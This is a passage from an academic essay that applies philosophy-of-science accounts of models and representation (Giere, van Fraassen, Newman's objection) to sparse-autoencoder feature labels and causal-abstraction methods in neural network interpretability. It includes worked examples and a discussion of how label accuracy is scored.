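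Giere was more concerned with what scientists assert when they use a model. He separated the definition of a model from a theoretical hypothesis about it. For example, we can define an ideal gas as anything that satisfies PV = nRT exactly. This definition is neither true nor false, so no experiment can count against it. A theoretical hypothesis claims that a real system resembles the model in stated respects and to a stated degree, such as "between 300 and 330 kelvin, the pressure in this cube stays within 1% of the pressure of an ideal gas." If the gauge shows 104 kilopascals in that temperature range where the model gives 110, the difference is more than 5%, so this hypothesis is false, though one that allowed a 10% difference would still fit the reading.

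The respects and degrees matter because, as Giere noted, anything is similar to anything else in countless ways. He concluded that similarity alone doesn't make a model represent something. A scientist does the representing. Giere wrote the full relation as "S uses X to represent W for purposes P", where S is a scientist or a group, X is a model and W is a part of the world.

Van Fraassen required a closer match than similarity. Two structures are isomorphic if we can pair their elements one to one so that all the relations among them match. We can embed a structure in a larger one if it is isomorphic to part of the larger structure. If the gauge shows 100, 105 and 110 kilopascals at 300, 315 and 330 kelvin, these readings match three points in the gas's state space, so we can embed them in the model. Van Fraassen called a theory empirically adequate if the observable phenomena can be embedded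 in one of its models. The rest of the model doesn't have to correspond to anything, so a physicist can accept a theory about electrons without believing that electrons exist.

Isomorphism is too strict for labels, which nearly always have exceptions, as "Arabic script" did. Steven French, James Ladyman and others use a weaker relation called partial isomorphism, but Giere's approach of stating the degree of similarity is simpler and shows clearly how much error a label allows.

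### Whether the need for rules has gone

The semantic view removes correspondence rules from the theory, and Suppe's encyclopedia article says it avoids them. But somebody still has to connect the number 105 with the cube of gas. An isomorphism can't do this, because it pairs the elements of two mathematical structures and the gas isn't one. French and Ladyman acknowledged the problem in 1999, when they described the relation between the lowest model in the hierarchy and reality as a more profound issue, "hardly something that the semantic approach alone can be expected to address".

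Truth raises a similar difficulty. M-Phi's *What Scientific Theories Could Not Be (Halvorson)* (2012), a post on a mathematical philosophy blog, objects that a theory has to be capable of being true, whereas a model or a collection of models is not. We could call a theory true if one of its models represents the world, but according to the post, nobody has explained precisely what it is for a structure to represent the world.

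Giere's theoretical hypotheses partly answer this, because they can be true or false. Suppe also held that putting forward a theory means specifying a structure and asserting a hypothesis about how phenomena map onto it. But such a hypothesis has to mention both the structure and the phenomena. The hypothesis about the cube contains "ideal gas", which the theory defines, and "this cube", which people already understood, so it has the form of a correspondence sentence. *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* (Kieval 2026) describes a similar element in Michael Weisberg's development of the similarity account. Weisberg calls it an assignment, and it specifies which parts of the target correspond to which parts of the model. Scientists often leave their assignments implicit in the habits of their field.

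By 2008 van Fraassen had come to treat the link between theory and world as a matter of use. He held that nothing represents anything unless someone uses, makes or takes it to do so, and he used maps as an example. A walker can't work out where she is from a city map alone, however accurate it is. She has to judge "I am here", and this judgement isn't part of the map. In the same way, an experimenter has to take a column of figures as the record of this particular gas. On van Fraassen's account, then, the link still has to be made, and the person using the representation makes it. In a 2020 discussion of a book by the philosopher Hans Halvorson, he still considered it crucial to extend formal methods to the way experiment and measurement connect theory to the world.

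The semantic view was also supposed to free theories from language, and here too it may have achieved less than it seemed to. Halvorson (2011), in *What scientific theories could not be*, argued that if theories are literally classes of models, some distinct theories count as the same and some equivalent theories count as different. Distinct theories could count as the same if, for example, their models consist of three objects in a row, each with some relation to the ones after it. This structure fits both a theory on which the relation is "heavier than" and one on which it is "older than". To tell the theories apart, we have to say which word goes with the relation.

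Clark Glymour showed how to protect the semantic view from Halvorson's criticisms by bringing language back in. Halvorson (2013), in *The semantic view, if plausible, is syntactic*, replied that the revised view treats theories as partly linguistic and can no longer do the philosophical work expected of the language-free version. Lutz (2015), in *What Was the Syntax-Semantics Debate in the Philosophy of Science About?*, went further and concluded that the two sides still disagreed only about their dependence on language, and that this difference was illusory. He had argued earlier, in *What's Right With a Syntactic Approach to Theories and Models?* (2010), that a theory made of sentences can be as well connected to the world as one made of models.

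The semantic view therefore moves the link out of the theory and into a separate claim about how the theory applies. This matters for labels because a correspondence rule could be a definition, as it was for Reichenbach, whereas a theoretical hypothesis has to be a claim that could turn out false.

### D's label as a theoretical hypothesis

Interpretability researchers do not appear to have described labels in these terms, but the semantic view is easy to apply to D. Activation space is a state space in which each point is a possible state of one layer at one token. The network's weights serve as a law of succession, since they determine the next layer's activations from the current layer's activations at all the relevant tokens. A researcher with access to the network can read the weights from a file, whereas physicists have to discover their laws. But the dimensions of activation space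 are neurons, many of which have no simple description, while the gas's state space has dimensions that people already understood, such as pressure.

With a threshold of 1, D marks off a region of this space. In the earlier example with three numbers, the region contains every point (x, y, z) where 0.8x + 0.6y is above 2. The point for "lessee" is just inside it, and the point for the word from the cake recipe is well outside. The label is a hypothesis about which texts put the network inside the region.

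The dictionary that contains D matches Suppes's description of a model of the data, since researchers choose its size and fit it to recorded activations, as the experimenter fits a line to her gauge readings. "This dictionary rebuilds the activations with an average error below 10%" is a hypothesis and can be true or false, but the dictionary itself is neither. That hypothesis is separate from any about labels, so D's label could be accurate or inaccurate however well the dictionary fits.

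In Suppes's hierarchy, a theory would sit above this model of the data. The closest candidate here is the superposition hypothesis, which doesn't predict that any feature will respond to contracts, so all the support for D's label has to come from examining D.

"Legal contracts" is too short to be a theoretical hypothesis, because it leaves out the respects and degrees. A full version might be:

> At layer 12 of this network, for 32-token passages chosen at random from a named collection of English web pages, D's activation goes above 1 on at least 70% of the passages from contracts, and at least 80% of the passages on which it goes above 1 come from contracts.

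Suppose a researcher tests this on 10,000 passages, of which 200 come from contracts. D goes above 1 on 180 passages, and 150 of these are from contracts. The first share is 150 out of 180, or 83%, and the second is 150 out of 200, or 75%, so the hypothesis passes. Suppose also that 20 of the other 30 passages come from statutes. If she changes "contracts" to "legal documents", the first share rises to 170 out of 180, or 94%. But if the sample contains 400 passages from legal documents, the second share falls to 170 out of 400, or 43%. So D's high values on statutes don't by themselves show that "legal documents" is the better label. Which label is better depends on which kind of error matters more, and that depends on what the label is used for, which Giere includes in his account as "for purposes P". A company that uses D to find contracts for its lawyers may not mind reading a few statutes,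 but it will want to know that D misses a quarter of the contract passages.

The collection of text has to be part of the hypothesis too. Suppose D always responds to 75% of contract passages and to about 0.3% of the rest, as in this test. The first share still changes a great deal with the number of contracts in the collection:

| Contract passages per 10,000 | D above 1 on contracts | D above 1 on other text | Share of D's activity that is on contracts |
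|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 31 | 33% |
| 200 | 150 | 30 | 83% |
| 5,000 | 3,750 | 15 | over 99% |

The same label would therefore look inaccurate on a collection of novels and news, and almost perfect on a law firm's archive. Two researchers may disagree about D's label only because they used different text.

To run any such test, someone has to decide which passages come from contracts, which is the link French and Ladyman left open. A passage of 32 tokens may contain only a list of dates, so the marker has to look at the whole document. If D is active on a passage from a lease that she marked as "not a contract" by mistake, she should correct the mark and keep D's label, just as the physicist kept her theory after using the wrong correction for air resistance. If the passage is in fact from a statute, D's activity on it counts against the hypothesis.

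### Whether the parts of a network have content

The hypothesis about D doesn't contain the word "represents", and some philosophers of science think the usual evidence doesn't justify adding it. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, distinguishes two senses of the word. In the functional sense, common in neuroscience and AI research, a representation is an internal pattern that has identifiable effects on behaviour. In the relational sense, common in the philosophy of science, a model represents a target outside itself, and its parts may or may not represent parts of that target.

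Scientific models vary in how many of their parts have such a meaning. In a linear regression, nearly every variable corresponds to something people have observed about the target. Physicists have simulated fluids with lattice gases, in which time moves in steps and everything happens at points on a flat grid. These simulations reproduce large-scale patterns of flow, but treating the details of the grid as details of a real fluid would lead to false conclusions. Duede accepts that neural networks represent their targets, because people interpret the inputs and outputs as quantities in the world. But he thinks networks are more like lattice gases than regressions, and that the evidence does not warrant a general belief that units, layers or weights represent individual aspects of the target.

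One of Duede's examples is a network that predicts a material's formation enthalpy, the heat a compound absorbs or gives off as it forms from its elements. The researchers who built it saw that its first layer seemed to group elements by their place in the periodic table, and concluded that it had learned essential knowledge of chemistry. Duede objects that they had assumed from the start that the layers have contents of this kind. He raises a similar problem for heat maps that show which parts of an image matter to a classifier. Even if a map seems to pick out an eagle's beak and eyes, inactive units may be just as important, and classifiers often rely on accidental clues such as the blurry backgrounds of wildlife photographs. He also argues that if every unit helps to represent every content, retraining the network or changing a single weight alters what all the units contribute, so there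 is no reason to expect any one unit to have a stable meaning.

Duede wrote before researchers began to label features by the million, and not all of his argument applies to their labels. SAE researchers share his doubts about single units and label directions instead. Bricken and colleagues found similar features in two models, which suggests that some directions depend less on chance details of training than Duede's argument implies. But his objection to assuming content at the start applies fully to labels. A labeller who looks for what D's top contexts have in common has already assumed that they have something in common, and Paulo and colleagues told their labelling model not to list alternatives.

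Duede also separates model-directed interpretation, which aims to explain how a network reaches its outputs, from world-directed interpretation, which aims to learn about the target from the network's parts. The full hypothesis about D is model-directed, and his argument does not count against it. Studying D to find out what makes a text a contract would be a world-directed use of the label, which on Duede's view the label does not justify.

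Kieval reaches a similar conclusion by asking what people can infer from a network. Scientists often reason about a model to learn about its target, as when an engineer studies a scale model of a bridge. Philosophers call this surrogative inference. Kareem Khalifa, Jared Millson and Mark Risjord hold that it requires five kinds of justification. One is characterization, which means interpreting the elements of the model using what scientists know about the target. Kieval argues that characterization is missing when scientists apply a general-purpose network to their data, because they accept its prediction without reasoning from any part of the network to a part of the world.

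Labels interpret a network's parts, but they need not fill this gap. Kieval considers two other interpretability methods, linear probes (simple classifiers that try to read a property from the activations) and activation patching (copying activations from one run into another to see what changes). He argues that they mainly explain the network itself. They may show that it uses information about some property, but this need not give people a representation from which they can reason about the target. The same is true of a label such as "legal contracts". This matters little to most users of a catalogue, who want to know about the network and can learn about contracts elsewhere.

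Kieval does think some networks represent their targets, because their designers built knowledge of the target into the architecture. He calls this indirect characterization. AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has a constraint that makes its estimated distances between amino acids obey the triangle inequality, so the distance from A to C can't be greater than the distance from A to B plus that from B to C. Real distances obey this rule, so the designers have some reason to think what the network learns tracks the structure of real proteins. Further evidence could overturn that reason, and the reason doesn't show what any particular part of the network means.

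An SAE may have an indirect characterization of its own, though Kieval doesn't discuss this case. Its target is another network, and its designers build in sparsity because they suppose that only a few properties matter at any one token. If they are right, they have some reason to think that the features in a dictionary track structure in the activations. But this reason applies to the dictionary as a whole and doesn't favor labeling D "legal contracts" over "legal documents". They still have to test D on text to choose between the two labels.

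## Proofs about how far a mapping to concepts is fixed

Van Fraassen's requirement that the phenomena match part of a model would be easy to meet if we could choose the relations freely. The mathematician Max Newman made this objection in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who had argued that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. Newman replied that if we say only that some relation with a given structure exists among a collection of things, we say almost nothing, because this is true of any collection of the right size. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) notes a similarity between Russell's view and the way some researchers speak of discovering the factors behind a network's data.

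Suppose that Ann is the mother of Bea, Bea of Cass, and Cass of Dot, and that we pair a penny, a nickel, a dime and a quarter with the four women in that order. Let R hold between two coins whenever "is the mother of" holds between the women paired with them. R then links the penny to the nickel, the nickel to the dime and the dime to the quarter, so it has exactly the structure of motherhood in this family. Each of the 24 ways to pair the coins with the women gives a different relation with this structure. So saying that some relation among these coins has the structure of motherhood in this family amounts to saying only that there are enough coins.

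The claim becomes informative once we name the relation. For example, it is false that each coin in the order penny, nickel, dime, quarter is heavier than the one before, because a dime is lighter than a nickel. But "heavier" describes more than structure, and Russell had said that we could know only structure. He conceded the point in a letter.

A Ramsey sentence has a milder form of the problem. It keeps its ordinary words, so an experiment can still refute it, but its claim about unobserved things may amount to little more than that enough of them exist. According to *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction* (2020), philosophers usually trace this to the sentence's second-order quantifiers, which range over all properties and relations, not just individual things.

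### Swapping a value between two inputs

Researchers who want to show that a network follows a particular algorithm have a similar freedom, because they choose which internal items count as the algorithm's variables. Under causal abstraction, a theory of when a detailed causal system carries out a simpler one, the network must respond to changes as the algorithm would, as well as sharing its structure. Changing a value inside the network has to change the output in the same way as the corresponding change in the algorithm.

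*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the addition of two-digit numbers as an example. The algorithm adds the ones digits, adds the tens digits, and stores whether to carry a one. It carries for 27 + 64, which gives 91, but not for 18 + 11. If we run the algorithm on 27 + 64 but replace the stored value with the value from 18 + 11, it no longer carries and the answer is 81.

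An interchange intervention makes the same swap in a network:

1. Run the network on 18 + 11 and on 27 + 64, and record the activation at one layer for each.
2. Translate both activations with an alignment map φ. This is an invertible function that turns an activation into a new list of the same length, in which one position (or several) stands for the carry.
3. In the list for 27 + 64, replace the carry position with its value from 18 + 11.
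4. Translate the altered list back into an activation and let the network finish from there.
5. Check whether it outputs 81.

Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers, and φ turns (x, y) into (x + y, x − y), where x + y stands for the carry. If 27 + 64 produces (3, 1) and 18 + 11 produces (1, 1), φ turns these into (4, 2) and (2, 0). Replacing the first number of (4, 2) with that of (2, 0) gives (2, 2), which translates back to (2, 0). The network then continues from (2, 0), although neither sum produced that activation.

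Interchange-intervention accuracy is measured on pairs of inputs held back for testing. It is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. If the outputs match after 930 of 1,000 swaps, the accuracy is 93%. When a task has only two equally common answers, guessing gives about 50%.

Researchers rarely write φ by hand. They usually use distributed alignment search, in which they keep the network's weights fixed and train φ so that the swaps produce the algorithm's answers. Before training, they choose what kind of function φ can be. Each variable needs its own neurons if φ must leave activations unchanged, but can lie along any direction if φ can rotate the space.

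In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) define implementation so that a system implements an algorithm only relative to a class of admissible translations. They had in mind an old problem raised by Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, it is trivial to find a system that implements a given computation. Many philosophers presumed that causal requirements would prevent this.

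### The theorem

Causal requirements do not prevent it if φ can be any invertible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that solves the task, given four further assumptions:

- It is possible to number the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as it is with texts.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer. This is input-injectivity, and it means that the network never loses information about its input.
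- At every layer, each possible output has some activation from which the network would produce it. This is output-surjectivity.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables a place in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.

The addition example shows why the theorem holds. There are 90 × 90 = 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers. Because they all produce different activations, φ can map each sum's activations to a list with that sum's own code number in every position. Suppose the lists have two positions, the first of which stands for the carry. If 27 + 64 has the code 5 and 18 + 11 has the code 8, their lists are (5, 5) and (8, 8). Anyone who knows which code belongs to which sum can then tell from the first position whether to carry.

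The swap produces (8, 5). No sum has this list, so we are still free to choose which activation φ translates into it. We can work out the algorithm's answer from the list by adding the numbers in sum 5 but carrying as in sum 8, which gives 81. By output-surjectivity, there are activations from which the network outputs 81. There are in fact infinitely many, so we pick one that is not yet in use and let φ translate it into (8, 5). If we do the same for all 65.6 million mixed lists, the accuracy is 100%.

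A map built this way is a giant lookup table that already contains the answer to every swap. After a swap, the network contributes only its ability to output 81 from some activation.

The same construction works for absurd algorithms. One such algorithm adds correctly but also stores whether the first number is prime, and adds 1 to the answer if the stored value is wrong. In ordinary use the stored value is always right, so the algorithm solves the task. By the theorem, any adding network that meets the assumptions also implements this algorithm, and a researcher could label a position in the translated list "first number is prime".

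Sutter and colleagues' proof requires both the network and the algorithm to solve the task, so their summary of the result as a mapping from any network to any algorithm is slightly too broad. The other assumptions are fairly plausible for language models. They proved that a transformer, the standard design for these models, almost surely has input-injectivity before training starts if its numbers have unlimited precision, although real computers round. Output-surjectivity can fail in theory, because some models have words that no activation would make them choose, but this seems to be rare in practice.

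### Random networks that pass the test

A proof that φ exists doesn't show that it can be learned from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity. The simplest left activations unchanged, the linear ones were essentially rotations, and the non-linear ones were neural networks that are easy to invert.

Their smaller task was hierarchical equality. The input is four short lists of numbers, and the correct output is true when the first two lists are equal and the last two are equal, or when neither pair is equal. One algorithm stores whether each pair is equal and then compares the two results. Where a trained network appeared to store these variables depended on the choice of map. With linear maps, accuracy fell sharply at the third layer, but with non-linear maps it was close to perfect at every layer. The most complex map also reached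 over 80% on a network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

The other task, indirect object identification, used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. A text introduces Juana and Kristi and later continues "Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The algorithm stores whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, so swapping this value should change the answer to "Kristi". Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. They also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with the two smallest fully trained models, which never learned the task.

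The theorem doesn't cover the random models, because they don't solve the task. This makes the result more worrying in practice. A model with random weights has learned nothing about who gave what to whom, so a perfect score is not by itself evidence that a model has learned the algorithm.

Simpler maps became more accurate during training, so training had changed something in the model that made the algorithm easier to find. The largest model began to do the task well at around step 3,000. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start, but maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on. Linear maps came close to perfect only for the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance.

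### How close the parallel with Newman is

Newman's objection and the theorem have much the same form. (The comparison is an argument and not part of the proof.)

| | Newman's objection | The theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | A collection of objects | The activations the network can have |
| Structure | A pattern of links | The algorithm's variables and how each depends on the others |
| Free choice | Any set of pairs counts as a relation | Any invertible function counts as an alignment map |
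| What the claim still requires | Enough objects | A network that solves the task, keeps its inputs distinct, can produce every output and has enough room |

The theorem most closely resembles the Ramsey-sentence version of the objection. The meaning of the network's output is fixed, so "91" has to mean 91, just as the ordinary words in a Ramsey sentence keep their meaning. Only the intermediate variables can be interpreted freely. A network that adds incorrectly therefore still fails, as does a theory that makes false predictions.

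The parallel is weaker for interventions. R can hold between the coins without anything happening to them, but after a swap the network has to continue from the altered activation and output 81, which is why the theorem needs output-surjectivity. A brick has no state from which it would output 81, so even an unrestricted map can't make it count as an adding machine. Causal requirements exclude some of the cases that worried Putnam and Searle, but they hardly restrict what we can say about a network that can produce any output.

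R also covers only the four coins, so if someone adds a fifth, we have to extend it by hand. A trained map, by contrast, gives a definite result even for inputs that were not in its training data, though that result can be wrong.

For feature labels, what matters most is whether the concept or the internal item is chosen first. In the theorem, researchers start with a concept and then look for an internal item that fits it. With D, training fixed the weights and threshold before anyone wrote "legal contracts". The claim that D's activation exceeds 1 on most contracts can therefore be false, whatever the theorem implies about other functions of the activations. The claim that the network has a variable for contracts somewhere is much weaker, and if any function of the activations counts as a variable, that claim is nearly as empty as the one about the coins.

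To give such claims more content, researchers have to restrict the choice of mapping. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to commentators on language models and linguistics, warns that an overly expressive method can find structure "that isn't really there". This warning assumes that some restriction is the right one, which could be because of how networks work or because researchers have agreed to use it.

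### Allowing only linear maps

The construction in the proof doesn't work if φ has to be linear. In a space of 512 dimensions, choosing where a linear map sends 512 independent activations determines where it sends all the others, so we can't place millions of mixed lists one at a time.

The usual justification is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode information in linear subspaces, such as lines and planes through the space of activations. Geiger and colleagues cite work that found linear variables for arithmetic, sentiment, truthfulness, syntax and other things. They say one reason to expect such variables is that later parts of a system can easily read out linearly available information. But they point out that the studies of language models assumed linearity from the start and so could not have found anything else.

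There are exceptions. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store symbols at different magnitudes along the same line, in layers like an onion, and a linear map can't separate them. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A linear map can still isolate the circle because it lies in a plane, but no single direction like D could represent the whole week. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model encoded non-linearly. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) describes concepts as often behaving like approximately linear directions but seldom lining up as perfectly as simple theories predict.

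Even if the hypothesis is true, linear maps can pass the test for the wrong reason. Sutter and colleagues (2026) show this with an invented rule of English, that a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject a plural one. Suppose that an activation is two numbers (g, n). The first is −1 after "man" and +1 after "woman", and has no influence on the verb. The second makes the verb plural if it is above zero, and is −0.5 in both cases because both nouns are singular. Let φ turn (g, n) into (g + n, g − n), so that "the man" gives (−1.5, −0.5) and "the woman" gives (0.5, 1.5). Replacing the first number for "the man" with the one for "the woman" gives (0.5, −0.5). This translates back to g = 0 and n = 0.5, so the network chooses a plural verb, as the invented rule predicts.

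The map φ has joined a direction that only distinguishes inputs to one that only affects outputs, so the swap wrongly suggests that gender controls the verb's number. The paper calls this combination a parasite feature and proves that an invertible linear map can produce one whenever the two directions exist and the activations are far enough apart along them. It proves a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

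In experiments, maps only slightly more flexible than rotations found the gender rule in Pythia-1B and a carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B, where earlier researchers had failed with rotations. When the researchers removed the two dimensions that the map had picked out in Llama, its accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The model therefore seems not to need them for addition, although networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The researchers speculate that an SAE could also merge two unrelated directions in this way. If D were such a feature, it could respond to contracts and steer the model towards writing them, even though the model did not use the direction that responds to contracts when writing them.

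Whether networks encode most information linearly is a factual question, and so far they often seem to, but counting only linear variables is a convention. If a researcher adopts this convention and finds no variable for the days of the week along any single direction, her result depends on the convention as well as on how the network encodes the days.

### Simpler maps and new inputs

Researchers could penalise non-linear maps for each layer instead of banning them. Suppose that a linear map scores 92% and an eight-layer map scores 100%. A penalty of half a percentage point per layer leaves the eight-layer map ahead by 96 to 92, but a penalty of two points per layer puts it behind by 84 to 92. No experiment can determine the right penalty. Researchers had the same argument about classifiers called probes. Some measured how much a probe could memorise and others measured the length of its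 description, but according to Sutter and colleagues they never settled the matter.

The penalty for complexity is a convention, but the scores that go into the calculation are facts. A researcher can report the accuracy at every level of complexity, for both the trained network and a random one, and let readers choose their own penalty. If a one-layer map is perfect on the trained network and poor on the random one, training has made a difference. Even this comparison depends partly on how we measure complexity, since a function that takes one layer in one type of map may take five in another.

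Another reason to prefer simple descriptions, even when they are somewhat less accurate, is that they allow for misrepresentation. Geiger and colleagues follow a common view that something can represent a property only if it could also misrepresent it. Suppose D is active on contracts and occasionally on wedding vows. If we always choose the description that fits best, D represents "contracts or wedding vows" and never misrepresents anything. We can call its activity on the vows an error only if we prefer the simpler description, "contracts". Geiger and colleagues suggest that simpler descriptions may also predict more, which would make the preference partly a matter of fact.

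The most direct way to expose a lookup table is to test it on inputs it doesn't contain. Sutter and colleagues did this for indirect object identification by training the map on one set of names and testing it on another, and accuracy was low. The earlier maps had been accurate on new sentences, but those sentences used names from the training set.

Whether a map carries over to new inputs is a question of fact once researchers have decided which inputs count as new, so generalisation is the least conventional of the restrictions so far. But the result can depend on that decision, as the names show. A failure may also come from too few training examples rather than from the absence of the variable. Success is not enough either. The parasite features also worked on held-out test data, because the map joined two directions that exist for new sentences as much as for old ones.

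### What the evidence can fix

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even if a network and an algorithm agree under every corresponding intervention, this does not determine where the network represents each variable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that two given models may have more than one alignment map between them.

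Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers state how much their evidence leaves open. They use "equivalence class" to mean a set of hypotheses that researchers can't tell apart using the available evidence. A quantity is identifiable up to an equivalence class if the evidence determines the correct class but not the correct hypothesis within it. For example, someone who sees only a penny's shadow can't tell whether a penny or a button of the same size cast it, but can rule out a pencil.

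The problem arises for any autoencoder that researchers judge only by how well it rebuilds activations. Suppose one unit has the value f₁ when the input contains speech and another has the value f₂ when it contains music, and that they contribute f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ to the rebuilt activation. Now define two new units:

g₁ = f₁ + f₂, with direction (d₁ + d₂)/2

g₂ = f₁ − f₂, with direction (d₁ − d₂)/2

Multiplying out g₁(d₁ + d₂)/2 + g₂(d₁ − d₂)/2 gives f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ again, so the two versions rebuild every activation equally well. But "speech" is a good label for f₁ and a bad one for g₁, which responds to music just as much. An SAE has less freedom than this, because its encoder can't output negative numbers and its sparsity penalty favours the old version, which has one active unit on speech alone where the new version has two. Joshi and colleagues reply that several sparse solutions can still score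 about equally well, so a good score doesn't show that the units are the only possible ones.

How much of the mapping needs to be fixed depends on the task. Researchers can separate contracts from other texts even if an invertible linear function has mixed the units together, because a boundary that separated the texts before the mixing has a counterpart afterwards. To steer a model towards contracts, they need to know which subspace belongs to the concept, but not the individual units inside it. To edit a single piece of knowledge, they need to know the individual unit, up to its scale.

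More varied data can make the class smaller. Joshi and colleagues describe an autoencoder trained on pairs of texts that differ in some concepts. If the concepts vary enough, the method provably recovers each one, apart from the order and scale of the units. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, it can't separate them. Researchers can check whether the data vary enough for the guarantee to hold.

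Suppose that every contract in a researcher's collection is in formal English and every other text is informal. The labels "legal contracts", "formal English" and "formal contracts" then fit D's activity equally well. The researcher has found that D responds to something these labels have in common. If she writes "legal contracts" in the catalogue because it is the most convenient of the three, she is choosing by convention, as Reichenbach's community did when it chose one metal bar over another. But she can still test the labels by adding some informal contracts and some formal letters. If D is active on the letters but not on the informal contracts, "legal contracts" is wrong.

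## Tests of whether a label predicts when a feature is active

Adding informal contracts and formal letters to a test makes sense only if the label "legal contracts" is a claim that the results could refute. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) makes falsifiability one of four conditions for an explanation to belong to mechanistic interpretability. The explanation must also concern the model itself and not a larger system around it, refer to real entities, and trace a causal process from start to finish.

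A label doesn't trace a process, so it could only be part of an explanation that does. But it is unusually easy to falsify. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that interpretability researchers can observe a network exactly and repeat their experiments perfectly, which few natural scientists can do. If a feature is active on a cake recipe when its label predicts it won't be, faulty equipment can't explain the mismatch.

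On the strictest version of this position, the label "legal contracts" is true if D is active when, and only when, the text is a legal contract. A contract on which D is inactive would make the label false, and so would a recipe on which D is active. Hardly any label would pass this test, so researchers measure how accurately a label predicts when its feature is active.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

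In 2023, Bills and colleagues introduced a method called simulation for testing labels of single neurons in GPT-2. A language model is given the label and a text, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Suppose D's activations at five tokens are 0, 2, 0, 0 and 3, and the model predicts 0, 8, 0, 2 and 10. The correlation is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, because the predictions rise and fall with the real values, even though they are larger overall.

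Simulation is expensive. EleutherAI, which develops open-source tools for AI research, estimated that earlier methods would cost about $200,000 for 1.5 million features of GPT-2, compared with $1,300 for its own pipeline using Llama 3.1. Paulo and colleagues made scoring cheaper by replacing simulation with yes-or-no questions. In detection, a judge, usually another language model, reads the label and some passages and picks out those in which the feature is active. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the judge decides whether the marks show where the feature is active. For D, the mark might be on "lessee" in one lease and on "Tuesday" in another. A label can therefore do well in detection and badly in fuzzing if it gives the right subject but doesn't help the judge find the right words.

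Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 passages through the network and counts D as active when its activation is above 1. D is active on 40 passages, the label fits 50, and 30 are in both groups.

| | D active | D inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label fits | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Label does not fit | 10 | 940 | 950 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of the passages fitting the label on which D is active, which is 30 out of 50, or 60%. Recall is the share of the passages activating D that fit the label, which is 30 out of 40, or 75%. Perfect precision would satisfy the "when" in the strict version, and perfect recall would satisfy the "only when". (For someone who uses D to find contracts, the two names change places, because D is then the predictor.)

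The overall share of correct predictions is less useful. It is 97% here, but a label that fits none of the passages would score 96%, because D is inactive on 960 of them.

### Easy and hard counterexamples

One remedy is to test equal numbers of active and inactive texts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave their judge 50 texts that activated a feature and 50 random texts that didn't. The score was the share of texts the judge classified correctly.

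The horses label would now score only 50%, but this scoring can favor labels that are too broad. Suppose the judge applies every label perfectly. With "legal contracts", it is right about 75% of the active texts and 98% of the inactive ones (940 out of 960), so the score is about 86%. Suppose the vaguer label "formal writing" fits all 40 active texts and 100 of the inactive ones. The judge is then right about all the active texts and 90% of the inactive ones, so the score rises to 95%, even though D is inactive on most of the formal writing in the collection.

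Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, also find that automatic explanations tend to be too broad. They propose testing explanations on inactive sentences that resemble the active ones. For D, a tester could draw all the inactive texts from the 100 formal passages. If the 20 inactive contracts are among these, "legal contracts" is right about 80% of the inactive texts, and "formal writing" is wrong about all of them:

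| Label | Precision | Recall | Score with random inactive texts | Score with formal inactive texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Legal contracts" | 60% | 75% | 86% | 78% |
| "Formal writing" | 29% | 100% | 95% | 50% |

They report that this way of choosing sentences exposes biases in existing methods. They also replace the single phrase with a multi-part explanation, which a search procedure refines step by step, and find that this improves the explanations.

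Harder counterexamples make a test more informative, but there is no natural limit to how hard they can be. If the tester used only contracts as the inactive texts, the label "legal contracts" would wrongly predict that D is active on every one of them. The score would fall to about 38%, although neither D nor the label had changed. A score on hard counterexamples is therefore useful for comparing labels, but it doesn't measure how often a label is wrong about ordinary text.

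Hard counterexamples matter most for ambitious labels. Researchers often look for reasoning features by comparing texts with and without reasoning, but texts that contain reasoning also tend to contain certain words and phrases. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* concludes that, in the settings it studied, SAEs can favour simple patterns that accompany reasoning. The label "reasoning" could then score well on random texts even if the feature responded only to those words and phrases.

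Lamsiyah and colleagues count the examples used to write a label as weak evidence for it, and correct predictions about unseen texts as moderate evidence. For stronger evidence, they require hard counterexamples and a demonstration that the label distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

### When many features share a label

A label can pass tests on hard counterexamples without distinguishing its feature from others. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined the labels that human experts had given to 722 features of two small language models. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82% of them shared a label with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", appeared on 101 features across 18 layers. On average, knowing only a feature's label left about as much uncertainty about which feature it was as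 a choice among seven equally likely features.

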